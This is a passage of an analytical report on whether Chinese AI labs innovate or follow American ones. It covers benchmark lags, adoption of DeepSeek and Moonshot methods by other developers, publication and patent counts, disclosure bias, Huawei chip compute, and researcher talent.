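Testers also handle safety filters differently. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request, the model refused, and testers could either count the refusal as a failure or send the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis sent about 8% of the tasks in its index to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers, which may make K3's lag look shorter than it was. The British and American institutes avoided this by testing American models with the filters off.

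Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks, because the model seems brittle outside them. scaling01 notes that Moonshot published 35 results, including 24 for vision or work with tools and none for hacking or very long texts. K3 did worse on Epoch AI's difficult FrontierMath problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Results on private tests count against the simplest version of this suspicion. K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on 657 private office tasks that involve several business programs. On AA-Briefcase, a private test built from long business projects, K3 came second with 1,543 points, against Fable 5's 1,574. It took nearly an hour per task there, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis lets models use as many tokens as their makers allow, so a slow model that keeps working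 on a task does better under its rules than under CAISI's.

### Lags as evidence about innovation

Fast followers should lag the frontier by a steady amount. If a laboratory waits until someone shows that a capability is possible and always takes about as long to reproduce it, its lag in months stays constant. Falling costs alone would also keep a poorer developer at a roughly fixed distance. The seven-month average that Epoch AI reports for 2023 to 2025 fits this pattern, although the lag varied widely, from four to 14 months.

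A laboratory may need to innovate even to stay a constant distance behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. If a Chinese laboratory's computing power grew more slowly and its lag stayed the same, something else had to make up the difference, such as better methods or training on another company's outputs.

Most series suggest that the lag is shrinking. Artificial Analysis claimed in *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to under three months, and AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. The main exception is CAISI's April 2026 estimate of eight months. The lag could be shrinking for several reasons, and each would lead us to expect different evidence elsewhere.

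| Explanation | What else one would expect | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better Chinese methods | The gap narrows on private tests too | K3 came first and second on two private tests, but V4 Pro was far behind on two others |
| Training aimed at well-known tests | The gap narrows mainly on public tests | V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on public tests only |
| Tests becoming too easy | Even small models score close to the leaders | GPT-5.4 mini scored 92% on the mathematics contests |
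| American companies holding models back | The gap widens when they release them | The lead over K3.1 Pro grew from 14 to 19 points during November |

Distillation would also shorten a lag, and if it is a factor, followers should do worst where they can't collect a leader's answers. These explanations are compatible. scaling01 adds that analysts tend to select the fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which makes the trend look steeper than it is for the whole country.

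American labs can lag too. In early November, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46, which was 11 points higher than xAI's best model, Grok 4.7. By this measure xAI was following Moonshot, but few people would conclude that American engineers can't innovate.

### Possible Chinese firsts

Being first is different evidence from being close behind, because no one can follow a capability that nobody else has shown. State of AI sets one possible standard for a Chinese lead, which is to hold first place on a broad, widely followed ranking through routine updates. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, not first, and lost that place in the next update. The Next Web reports that R1 briefly matched the best American model on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since. Those were real wins with voters, but Epoch AI's broader index shows no Chinese model at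 the frontier.

Chinese models have matched or led the frontier on some narrower tests. K3 led a ranking of models at building web pages, and scaling01 puts it level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test has only 66 tasks, so the lead is two tasks. In Moonshot's own run, Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro. On a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, against 93% for a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. K3 had scored 58% three months earlier, so Moonshot fixed a weakness quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already shown that models could do this work.

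Video is the strongest case for a Chinese lead. OpenAI demonstrated its Sora video generator in February 2024 but did not open it to the public until December. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, had by then been letting people use its Kling generator since June. A year after Kling's release, the first version of ByteDance's Seedance took the top place in Artificial Analysis' video rankings, where people choose between two clips made from the same instructions. It ranked ahead of Google's Veo 3 but lacked Veo 3's new ability to generate matching sound along with the picture.

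Seedance's first place meets half of the standard Hassabis set when he asked whether Chinese laboratories could go beyond the frontier. ByteDance led in picture quality, and Google and OpenAI had to catch up. But it led by doing a known task better than anyone else, which ranks as an improvement on the scale of novelty. A new capability would require a Chinese model to do something no earlier model could do, as GPT-3 and o1 did for text.

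## Checking which methods other laboratories adopt

Test scores compare finished models, so they can't settle which ideas inside those models were useful. The methods that rival laboratories adopt are better evidence. A laboratory that builds someone else's method into a large model risks its own training budget on it, so adoption is a stronger sign of usefulness than praise or a citation. It is a weaker sign of novelty, because rivals also adopt old ideas that someone has finally made work.

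### Where to look

Some developers say whose methods they adopted. Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company writes in its launch post that the model's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Like V3, Inkling has 256 ordinary experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses a bias to balance the load among them. However, it has two shared experts instead of one and sends each token to six ordinary experts instead of eight.

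Developers that don't name their sources still reveal a good deal if they release the weights, because other people need the model's settings to run it. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 at the start of December 2025, and Red Hat's *Run Mistral Large 3 & Ministral 3 on vLLM* (2025) gave instructions for running it the day it was released. The cloud company Vultr's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists the main settings, which look similar to those of DeepSeek-V3.

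| Setting | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers per token) | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 675 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 41 billion |

Two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose the same first three numbers. Mistral did change the experts, using 128, half as many as V3, with four active at a time. Nearly all of V3's parameters are in its experts, so a model of the same total size with half as many must make each one about twice as large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released four months earlier, also has 128 experts and uses four, but these round numbers are so common that the match is weak evidence of copying. Mistral announced that it had trained its model from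 scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which makes the model a reimplementation rather than a copy.

The software that runs a model is a third source. In *Mistral 3 large*, a discussion among users of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, one commenter calls the model "essentially a DeepSeekV3 architecture" with renamed parameters and added vision. These volunteers have to work out how a model operates before they can run it, and they have no stake in who gets the credit. Raschka found in Inkling's settings and code that its long-range attention layers encode relative position only up to 1,024 tokens back, which readers of the launch post could easily miss.

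Checking a single document can miss Chinese influence that a lab acknowledges elsewhere. The Hugging Face page for Inkling describes the architecture and training data without mentioning DeepSeek or Moonshot, but the launch post credits both.

### Adoption outside China

The table lists six models from outside China that share something with earlier Chinese work. The delay is the time between the Chinese publication and the release of the adopter's model.

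| Developer and model | Release | Shared with earlier Chinese work | Delay | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Llama Nemotron | March 2025 | Training answers written by R1 | 2 months | Nvidia published the data |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | One shared expert (DeepSeek) | 15 months | Resemblance only |
| Mistral, Large 3 | December 2025 | Layout of V3 | 11 months | Matching settings |
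| Arcee, Trinity Large | Early 2026 | Gated attention (Alibaba), a bias for each expert (DeepSeek) | 9 and 13 months | Named techniques |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Super | Spring 2026 | Shared expert, multi-token prediction (DeepSeek) | About 15 months | Resemblance only |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | July 2026 | V3's experts and load balancing | Nearly 19 months | The company's own statement |

The delays are longer than the time rivals took to be convinced, because a developer fixes a model's design months before release. Thinking Machines also did not open until early 2025, after V3 had come out.

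The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American model that uses ideas from two Chinese companies. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active at a time. It uses gated attention, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. It also adapts DeepSeek's method of updating the experts' biases by limiting the size of the changes and taking earlier ones into account. Arcee was trying to improve on DeepSeek's idea, much as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with American ideas.

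The evidence on Nvidia is less clear. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a shared expert, and the model makes two extra predictions by using one module twice. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), reusing the module helps the model draft several tokens in sequence, each building on the last. DeepSeek's extra predictions, unlike Meta's, also build on one another, which suggests that V3 had some influence on Nvidia. But multi-token prediction and the prototype of the shared expert both came from American companies.

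Mark Zuckerberg's comments to investors are better evidence of DeepSeek's influence on Meta than the design of Llama 4. In January 2025, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. Llama 4, released in April, was the first Llama series to use a mixture of experts. But three months is a short time to redesign a large model, so Meta had probably chosen that design before DeepSeek's V3 appeared.

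American developers have mostly passed over latent attention, DeepSeek's best candidate for a new method. Nemotron 3 Super uses Google's grouped-query attention with only two groups and 128 numbers in each key and value, so each attention layer caches 2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token, compared with 576 for latent attention. Inkling also uses grouped-query attention, and 55 of its 66 layers look back only 512 tokens. Chen Zhang, who has written a history of sparse attention, traces such windows in open models to Mistral and notes that Google and OpenAI later used them in theirs. Latent attention evidently isn't the only way to keep the cache small, but its use in Mistral Large 3 and several Chinese models shows that it is a good one.

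Muon's spread is also weak evidence for Chinese influence. Arcee and Thinking Machines both train with it, but Muon is American, and one of its seven inventors, Jeremy Bernstein, works at Thinking Machines. To keep the weights from growing, Thinking Machines ties weight decay to the square of the step size, whereas Moonshot uses a fixed setting. Moonshot's contribution was to show publicly that the optimiser worked in very large models. That may well have encouraged others to use it, but their settings files wouldn't show whether it did.

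### American products on Chinese models

Companies can also build directly on the finished weights without adopting the methods. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, writes that prominent American developers now do this, so American and Chinese developers are borrowing from each other. Perplexity's censorship-free version of R1 was an early case. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap.

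In March 2026 the programming company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without naming the model it was based on. A user soon found a Kimi identifier in the software's traffic, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5.

Inkling was also trained on some Kimi output, but accounts differ on how much. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the "final training phase". The company's own post says this data served only to start post-training and took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, and Inkling's later reasoning gains came from that stage.

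Products like these are better evidence of value for money than of invention. An American company that wants to adapt a strong model needs downloadable weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models. Cursor's choice shows that Kimi K2.5 was among the best models it could legally modify, but not that Moonshot had found something new.

### Borrowing within China

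Chinese laboratories adopt one another's methods quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K2 less than seven months after DeepSeek released V3, and K2's settings file specifies DeepSeek's V3 software for loading the model. Moonshot had enlarged the pool of experts and halved the number of attention heads. DeepSeek first released its sparse attention in an experimental model in September 2025, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5 less than five months later.

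Moonshot took longer to adopt sparse attention. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro uses it in the 24 layers where K3 had latent attention over the whole text. This is strong evidence that Moonshot's engineers thought the method was worthwhile, since they already had a working alternative of their own and would be crediting a direct competitor. The switch doesn't show whether sparse attention improved the model's answers, because Moonshot increased the post-training budget at the same time.

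Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in the second half of 2026, combines more borrowed parts. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists 34 layers of Moonshot's delta attention, 11 layers that combine DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, and DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections. The serving instructions in vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* independently confirm the two kinds of attention. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, calls it the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. But K3.1 Pro combines them too, the two models came out within months of each other, and both laboratories had read the same two papers, so being first counts for little.

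Some adoption is a matter of convenience. Once volunteers have written fast software for DeepSeek's designs, a developer that reuses those designs gets the software free, while an equally good design without such software would cost more to serve. Adoption therefore reflects a method's documentation and licence as well as its technical quality.

### Counting papers, patents and models

Bibliographic counts cover far more work than a handful of model reports. The best-known collection is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

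| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| AI patents still uncited after ten years | 44% | 19% |
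| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

China publishes more papers, but the United States leads on most measures of influence. In 2024, the United States had 7.3% of publications and 46 of the top 100 papers, while China had 17.8% of publications and 41 of the top 100. An American paper was therefore about 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to reach the top 100, though this figure is rough because the database lists no country for 39% of publications.

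Where the citations come from also matters. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research* (2023) found that Chinese AI papers received half or less of their citations from abroad, while American papers received more than half. A large domestic research community can therefore raise a country's citation count even if its papers have little influence abroad. The study still judged the two countries nearly equal in the fundamentals of AI research.

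Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and high citation rates. The numbers change as it adds older models. The online edition of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, but the ratio is almost unchanged. Alibaba had 11 in the earlier count, one fewer than Google and four more than Anthropic, so releasing many models raises a company's count.

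Patent totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI patent. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* describes research that found the US government's official method identifies fewer than four in ten AI patents. With a better classifier, the researchers counted 183,302 Chinese and 48,197 American grants in 2023, a ratio of 3.8. Stanford HAI's 2024 figures give a ratio of about 6.

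The two sources also disagree on who learns from whom. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that the reverse is much rarer. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese inventors rely more on American frontier knowledge than Americans do on Chinese. Patent rules may explain part of the disagreement. American applicants must disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, so American patents tend to list more references, which raises the raw count of Chinese patents cited. In any case, universities and state-owned companies hold a large share of China's AI patents, while DeepSeek and Moonshot published their main methods in papers.

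### Measuring disruption

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that opens a direction from one that polishes an existing method. The disruption index tries to. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses a version that counts later papers published within five years:

D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_r)

Here n_f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_b the number that cite both, and n_r the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the paper's predecessors, and a negative score means the paper mostly consolidated earlier work.

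Studies that compare countries usually cover all the sciences, not just AI. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) finds that since 2000 Chinese papers have converged with Western ones on one measure of disruption and still trail on another, though the gap is narrowing. These results fit a shift from imitation towards invention, if the measures of disruption reflect invention.

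There are good reasons to doubt that the disruption index measures scientific innovation. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) ranked countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while India ranked 26th and China ranked 66th with 26.9%. One explanation is that papers score higher when their readers cite local work instead of the international literature.

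Missing data distorts patent comparisons in a similar way. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that American inventors appear less disruptive than those of China, Japan, South Korea and every major European country when researchers use only US patent records. Those records omit many references to foreign patents, which makes foreign inventions look as if they had no predecessors. After researchers added the missing references, American patents were significantly more disruptive than those from every major European country.

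There is less research on AI alone. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* analysed five million AI papers and found that the two countries have led the field in impact and novelty since 2000. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) applied the disruption index to AI papers, but to compare universities with companies rather than countries with each other. It found that papers by industry-only teams were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive.

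The index would also be misleading for these methods. Almost every later paper on latent attention cites the Transformer paper too, which lowers the score of DeepSeek's work however original it was. The usual version of the index needs five years of citations, so V2 can't have a full score before 2029.

### What American secrecy hides

Every measure so far depends on what developers choose to reveal, and the leading American laboratories reveal much less than the leading Chinese ones, which biases the measures in different directions. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, the amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Chinese developers withhold information too, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, some of them Chinese, were released without their training code. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their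 weights and describe their methods, and their references show whose ideas they used.

| Measure | What outsiders can't see | Country it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Who published a method first | American methods already in private use | China |
| American use of Chinese methods | Borrowing by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | United States |
| Chinese use of American methods | Little, because Chinese reports cite their sources | United States |
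| Papers and top-cited papers | Research that American companies kept private | China |
| Patents | Methods that companies keep as trade secrets | China |
| Notable models | Models that never leave the laboratory | China, slightly |

A Chinese laboratory can therefore look more inventive than it is, because nobody can see which American laboratory used a method first. It can also look more derivative than it is, because its borrowing is on record, unlike its rivals'. This second distortion could be large. If Thinking Machines had released Inkling as a closed model, with no launch post about its design, outsiders wouldn't know that it borrowed from V3. The public learned from a Bloomberg report in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, among other companies' models, to train a successor to Llama.

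The top-cited papers allow a rough estimate of how much secrecy has affected publication counts. Between 2021 and 2024 the American total in the top 100 fell by 18, from 64 to 46. The number of purely industrial papers fell by 11, from 17 to 6, although companies were producing over 90% of notable models. If all 11 lost papers had been American and had disappeared because of secrecy, secrecy would explain about three-fifths of the American decline. The true share is probably smaller, since some of those papers were Chinese and company researchers may simply have written fewer influential ones. Secrecy would not explain China's gain of eight papers.

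Later disclosures correct some of the bias. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to its settings, it uses grouped-query attention and has no shared expert. OpenAI had apparently not switched to DeepSeek's design, at least for this model, but it had good reason to keep its best methods out of a free one. Competitors' remarks also help, because people such as Amodei and OpenAI's Mark Chen can compare the public methods with private ones. Both credited DeepSeek with real ideas.

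Independent rediscovery is a rougher guide to what closed laboratories probably know. Several groups found similar corrections to Muon within months, so a closed laboratory with ten times the compute had very likely found one too. A private American precedent is somewhat less likely for latent attention than for the Muon corrections. Latent attention has been public since May 2024, and no American laboratory appears to have claimed that it used the method earlier, although this is weak evidence because these companies rarely discuss their designs.

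Another correction is to compare only developers that publish their methods. Chinese and American developers in this group adopt methods from each other. Moonshot took the compressed-expert design for K3 from Nvidia, and Thinking Machines took the expert design for Inkling from DeepSeek. This comparison treats both countries equally but leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose researchers can read every DeepSeek paper but have published little about how they have used them.

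## Judging whether a follower has the means to lead

A laboratory can supply other companies with useful methods for years without ever building the strongest model itself. To take the lead, it needs researchers with good ideas, enough compute to test them at scale, and owners willing to pay for work that may fail. Outsiders can estimate these only roughly. The possibility that a Chinese laboratory will take the lead deserves attention because Chinese companies have gone from following to leading in other industries.

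### The precedent of electric cars

Several of China's leading AI researchers met in Beijing in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates their discussion. Tencent's Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, was optimistic about China's chances. He said Chinese companies replicate new discoveries very quickly and often improve on them, and gave electric vehicles as an example.

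| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Researchers at the University of Texas describe lithium iron phosphate, a cheap battery material |
| 2003 | BYD, a battery maker in Shenzhen, buys a car company |
| 2009 | The Chinese government starts a national subsidy programme for electric vehicles |
| 2012 | Tesla launches the Model S |
| 2017 | The Chinese company CATL becomes the largest maker of electric-car batteries |
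| 2020 | Tesla starts using CATL's iron phosphate batteries in cars it builds in Shanghai |
| 2025 | BYD sells more battery-electric cars than Tesla over a full year |

The history of iron phosphate batteries resembles that of Muon, since Chinese companies took an American idea and made it work on a large scale. Tesla's adoption of CATL's batteries also showed the method's worth. BYD took 16 years from the start of the subsidies to outsell Tesla, while Chinese AI developers have had only four years since ChatGPT.

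The comparison with electric cars fails in several ways. BYD's lead is in sales, and a Chinese laboratory could similarly lead in users while its models trailed the frontier. Electric cars made the established carmakers' skill with engines less valuable, and those companies had profitable petrol cars to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no such reason to hold back. Most importantly, Chinese companies came to make most of the world's car batteries, while American companies design the best AI chips and the US government controls their sale to China.

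### Compute in the two countries

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 74%. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to examine a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and three of them appeared to be running. From Huawei's sales over time, they inferred that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.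 Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

The main source on DeepSeek's own capacity is the leaked transcript of its investor meeting, which is better supported now than when it was first reported. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, write that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript and dated the meeting to May 2026, although the company did not respond. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. This matches the low end of the range implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

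| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, according to Liang, May 2026 | 20,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | About 1.1 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.7 million |

The third row is Epoch AI's sales estimate of 907,000 chips multiplied by 0.76, the 910C's performance relative to an H100. By this estimate, all the 910Cs in China together would provide about 40% of the compute OpenAI alone had in 2025. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, so the table understates the country's total.

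The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's computing output that year at about 1% of Nvidia's.

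A change in American export policy could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have more than four times the capacity of all the 910Cs in the table.

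### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, is the best evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model. Meituan reports training it on more than 50,000 of them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checks whether that is plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active per token, and it was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for compute, training it would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

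Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the 910B or a similar chip. Assuming Meituan used the 910B, Cunningham estimates that training took about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to restart from an earlier saved version of the model after a failure. Nobody outside the company can verify this, and it has not disclosed how long training took or how much time it lost to faults. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so Meituan has shown that Chinese chips can complete such a run but not that they can produce a leading model.

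DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is less clear. The company optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 of these chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's current ones. Cunningham finds that 16,000 could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but sees no proof that V4's pre-training ran on them. American researcher Nathan Lambert visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026 and found that most still trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's for inference, according to 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026).

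A chip's disadvantage depends on the job. Inference often spends its time moving data through memory, and there Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300s equals about three of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs. Pre-training needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, which raises the ratio to between eight and ten. By that measure, 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model of K3's size, compared with five days for 50,000 GB300s. Horinger's 910Cs would do the training work of only 26,000 to 33,000 H100s. Chinese chips also have weak software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented.

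DeepSeek is nevertheless investing in Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the company wants at least 160,000 950DTs. By Cunningham's training ratio, that many would equal 40,000 to 50,000 H100s. This would more than triple the capacity Liang described but still be less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's.

### How much compute a discovery takes

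A laboratory can develop a good idea without the biggest data centre. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he added up the FLOP in the original paper's experiments and recorded how much hardware the researchers had. About half the methods could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training, because they only sped up an existing calculation without changing its result.

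Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in China. However, the experiments behind each method use about 2.5 times as many FLOP every year. If that continued, a typical method in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed V3's chips reached in practice, that is about 820,000 chip-hours, or 41 hours on all of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips. If only one idea in ten worked, each success would take ten tests on average, or 17 days. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need about half an hour for one test and five hours for ten.

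Barnett's estimates are too low because they count only the experiments in each method's published paper, leaving out failures, earlier work and later tests on larger models. Those later tests can decide whether a method is useful. MiniMax's linear attention, for example, seemed to work in small models but had problems in larger ones. The sample also excludes closed laboratories and reasoning methods.

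Epoch AI considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute can compete with them. Such a laboratory could invent methods faster, copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing faster could put it ahead of the leaders, and each route closes the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the larger ones. A small laboratory can take more risks because it loses less when a training run fails. But larger laboratories can run more experiments, read the same papers and hire the smaller one's staff, and they gain more from methods that work better at scale.

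Epoch AI thinks distillation could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably not close it, and it expects compute to decide who leads. It allows for an exception if someone makes a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. A Chinese laboratory's best chance of leading is therefore probably a new research direction, possibly continual learning, that depends more on ideas than on chips.

### Whether scarcity produced the savings

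Many people argue that the chip shortage made Chinese laboratories inventive. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that they found cheaper forms of attention because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first just used more of it. Liang's account supports this. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) quotes him as saying that big companies can solve problems by adding resources, while DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first so that it can train larger models on limited chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, similarly said in Beijing that the poor have to design algorithms and computing systems together, while the rich have little incentive to do so.

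Many of the savings predate the controls, which began in October 2022. Google published its mixture of experts for language models in 2017 and multi-query attention in 2019. Barnett's list includes ZeRO, a 2020 Microsoft method that saves memory by splitting the model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data among chips instead of copying them onto each one. It also includes FlashAttention, which American researchers published a few months before the controls. If scarcity were the main cause, the savings should have come after the controls began, and mostly from laboratories short of chips.

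Five of the nine ideas in this report's table of origins for V3, V4 and K3 were public before the controls. Two of the other four came from the United States, including compressed experts, which came from Nvidia, the company least likely to run out of chips. The remaining two, hyper-connections and attention residuals, were Chinese, but they improve quality and use slightly more compute. The best evidence that scarcity drove innovation is therefore the attention methods, especially latent and sparse attention. But even these save money on long texts, which every company that serves customers wants to do.

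Chinese laboratories also reacted differently to the same export controls. In 2023 most reused Llama's design, while DeepSeek worked on its own. DeepSeek was one of the better-supplied companies, because its parent fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the controls. Money and freedom to experiment explain that difference better than a shortage of chips.

Some of the engineering was clearly a response to scarcity. Nvidia slowed the H800's links only to comply with the export controls, and DeepSeek compensated by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data between servers. LongCat's design also suits weak chips, because the model looks up common token patterns stored in a block of 135 billion parameters instead of calculating them. But DeepSeek's fix for rounding errors in 8-bit training doesn't count as a response to scarcity, since the unrestricted H100 has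 the same weakness.

The controls probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on and made savings more urgent. The evidence doesn't show that they would have invented less with more chips. Barnett thinks it plausible that scarcity changes which methods people develop, but his data come from a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

### The researchers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. They found that nearly all had studied or trained in China and that more than half had never left the country to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek evidently didn't depend on hiring people from American AI companies.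 But the study relies on the affiliations in publication records, and long author lists don't show who had the important ideas.

Lambert was struck by how young the staff were at the laboratories he visited, where researchers in their early twenties worked on core projects. He thought their lack of fixed habits helped them follow new developments quickly, which is a different skill from originating them.

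Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Companies within China also compete fiercely for researchers. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), the analyst David Lin describes ByteDance and Tencent offering millions to rivals' researchers. Liang told his investors that keeping the team stable was the one thing he could not compromise on. A useful check is therefore whether the people who wrote a laboratory's best papers still work there, which outsiders can partly tell by comparing author lists.

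### Incentives and exploratory work

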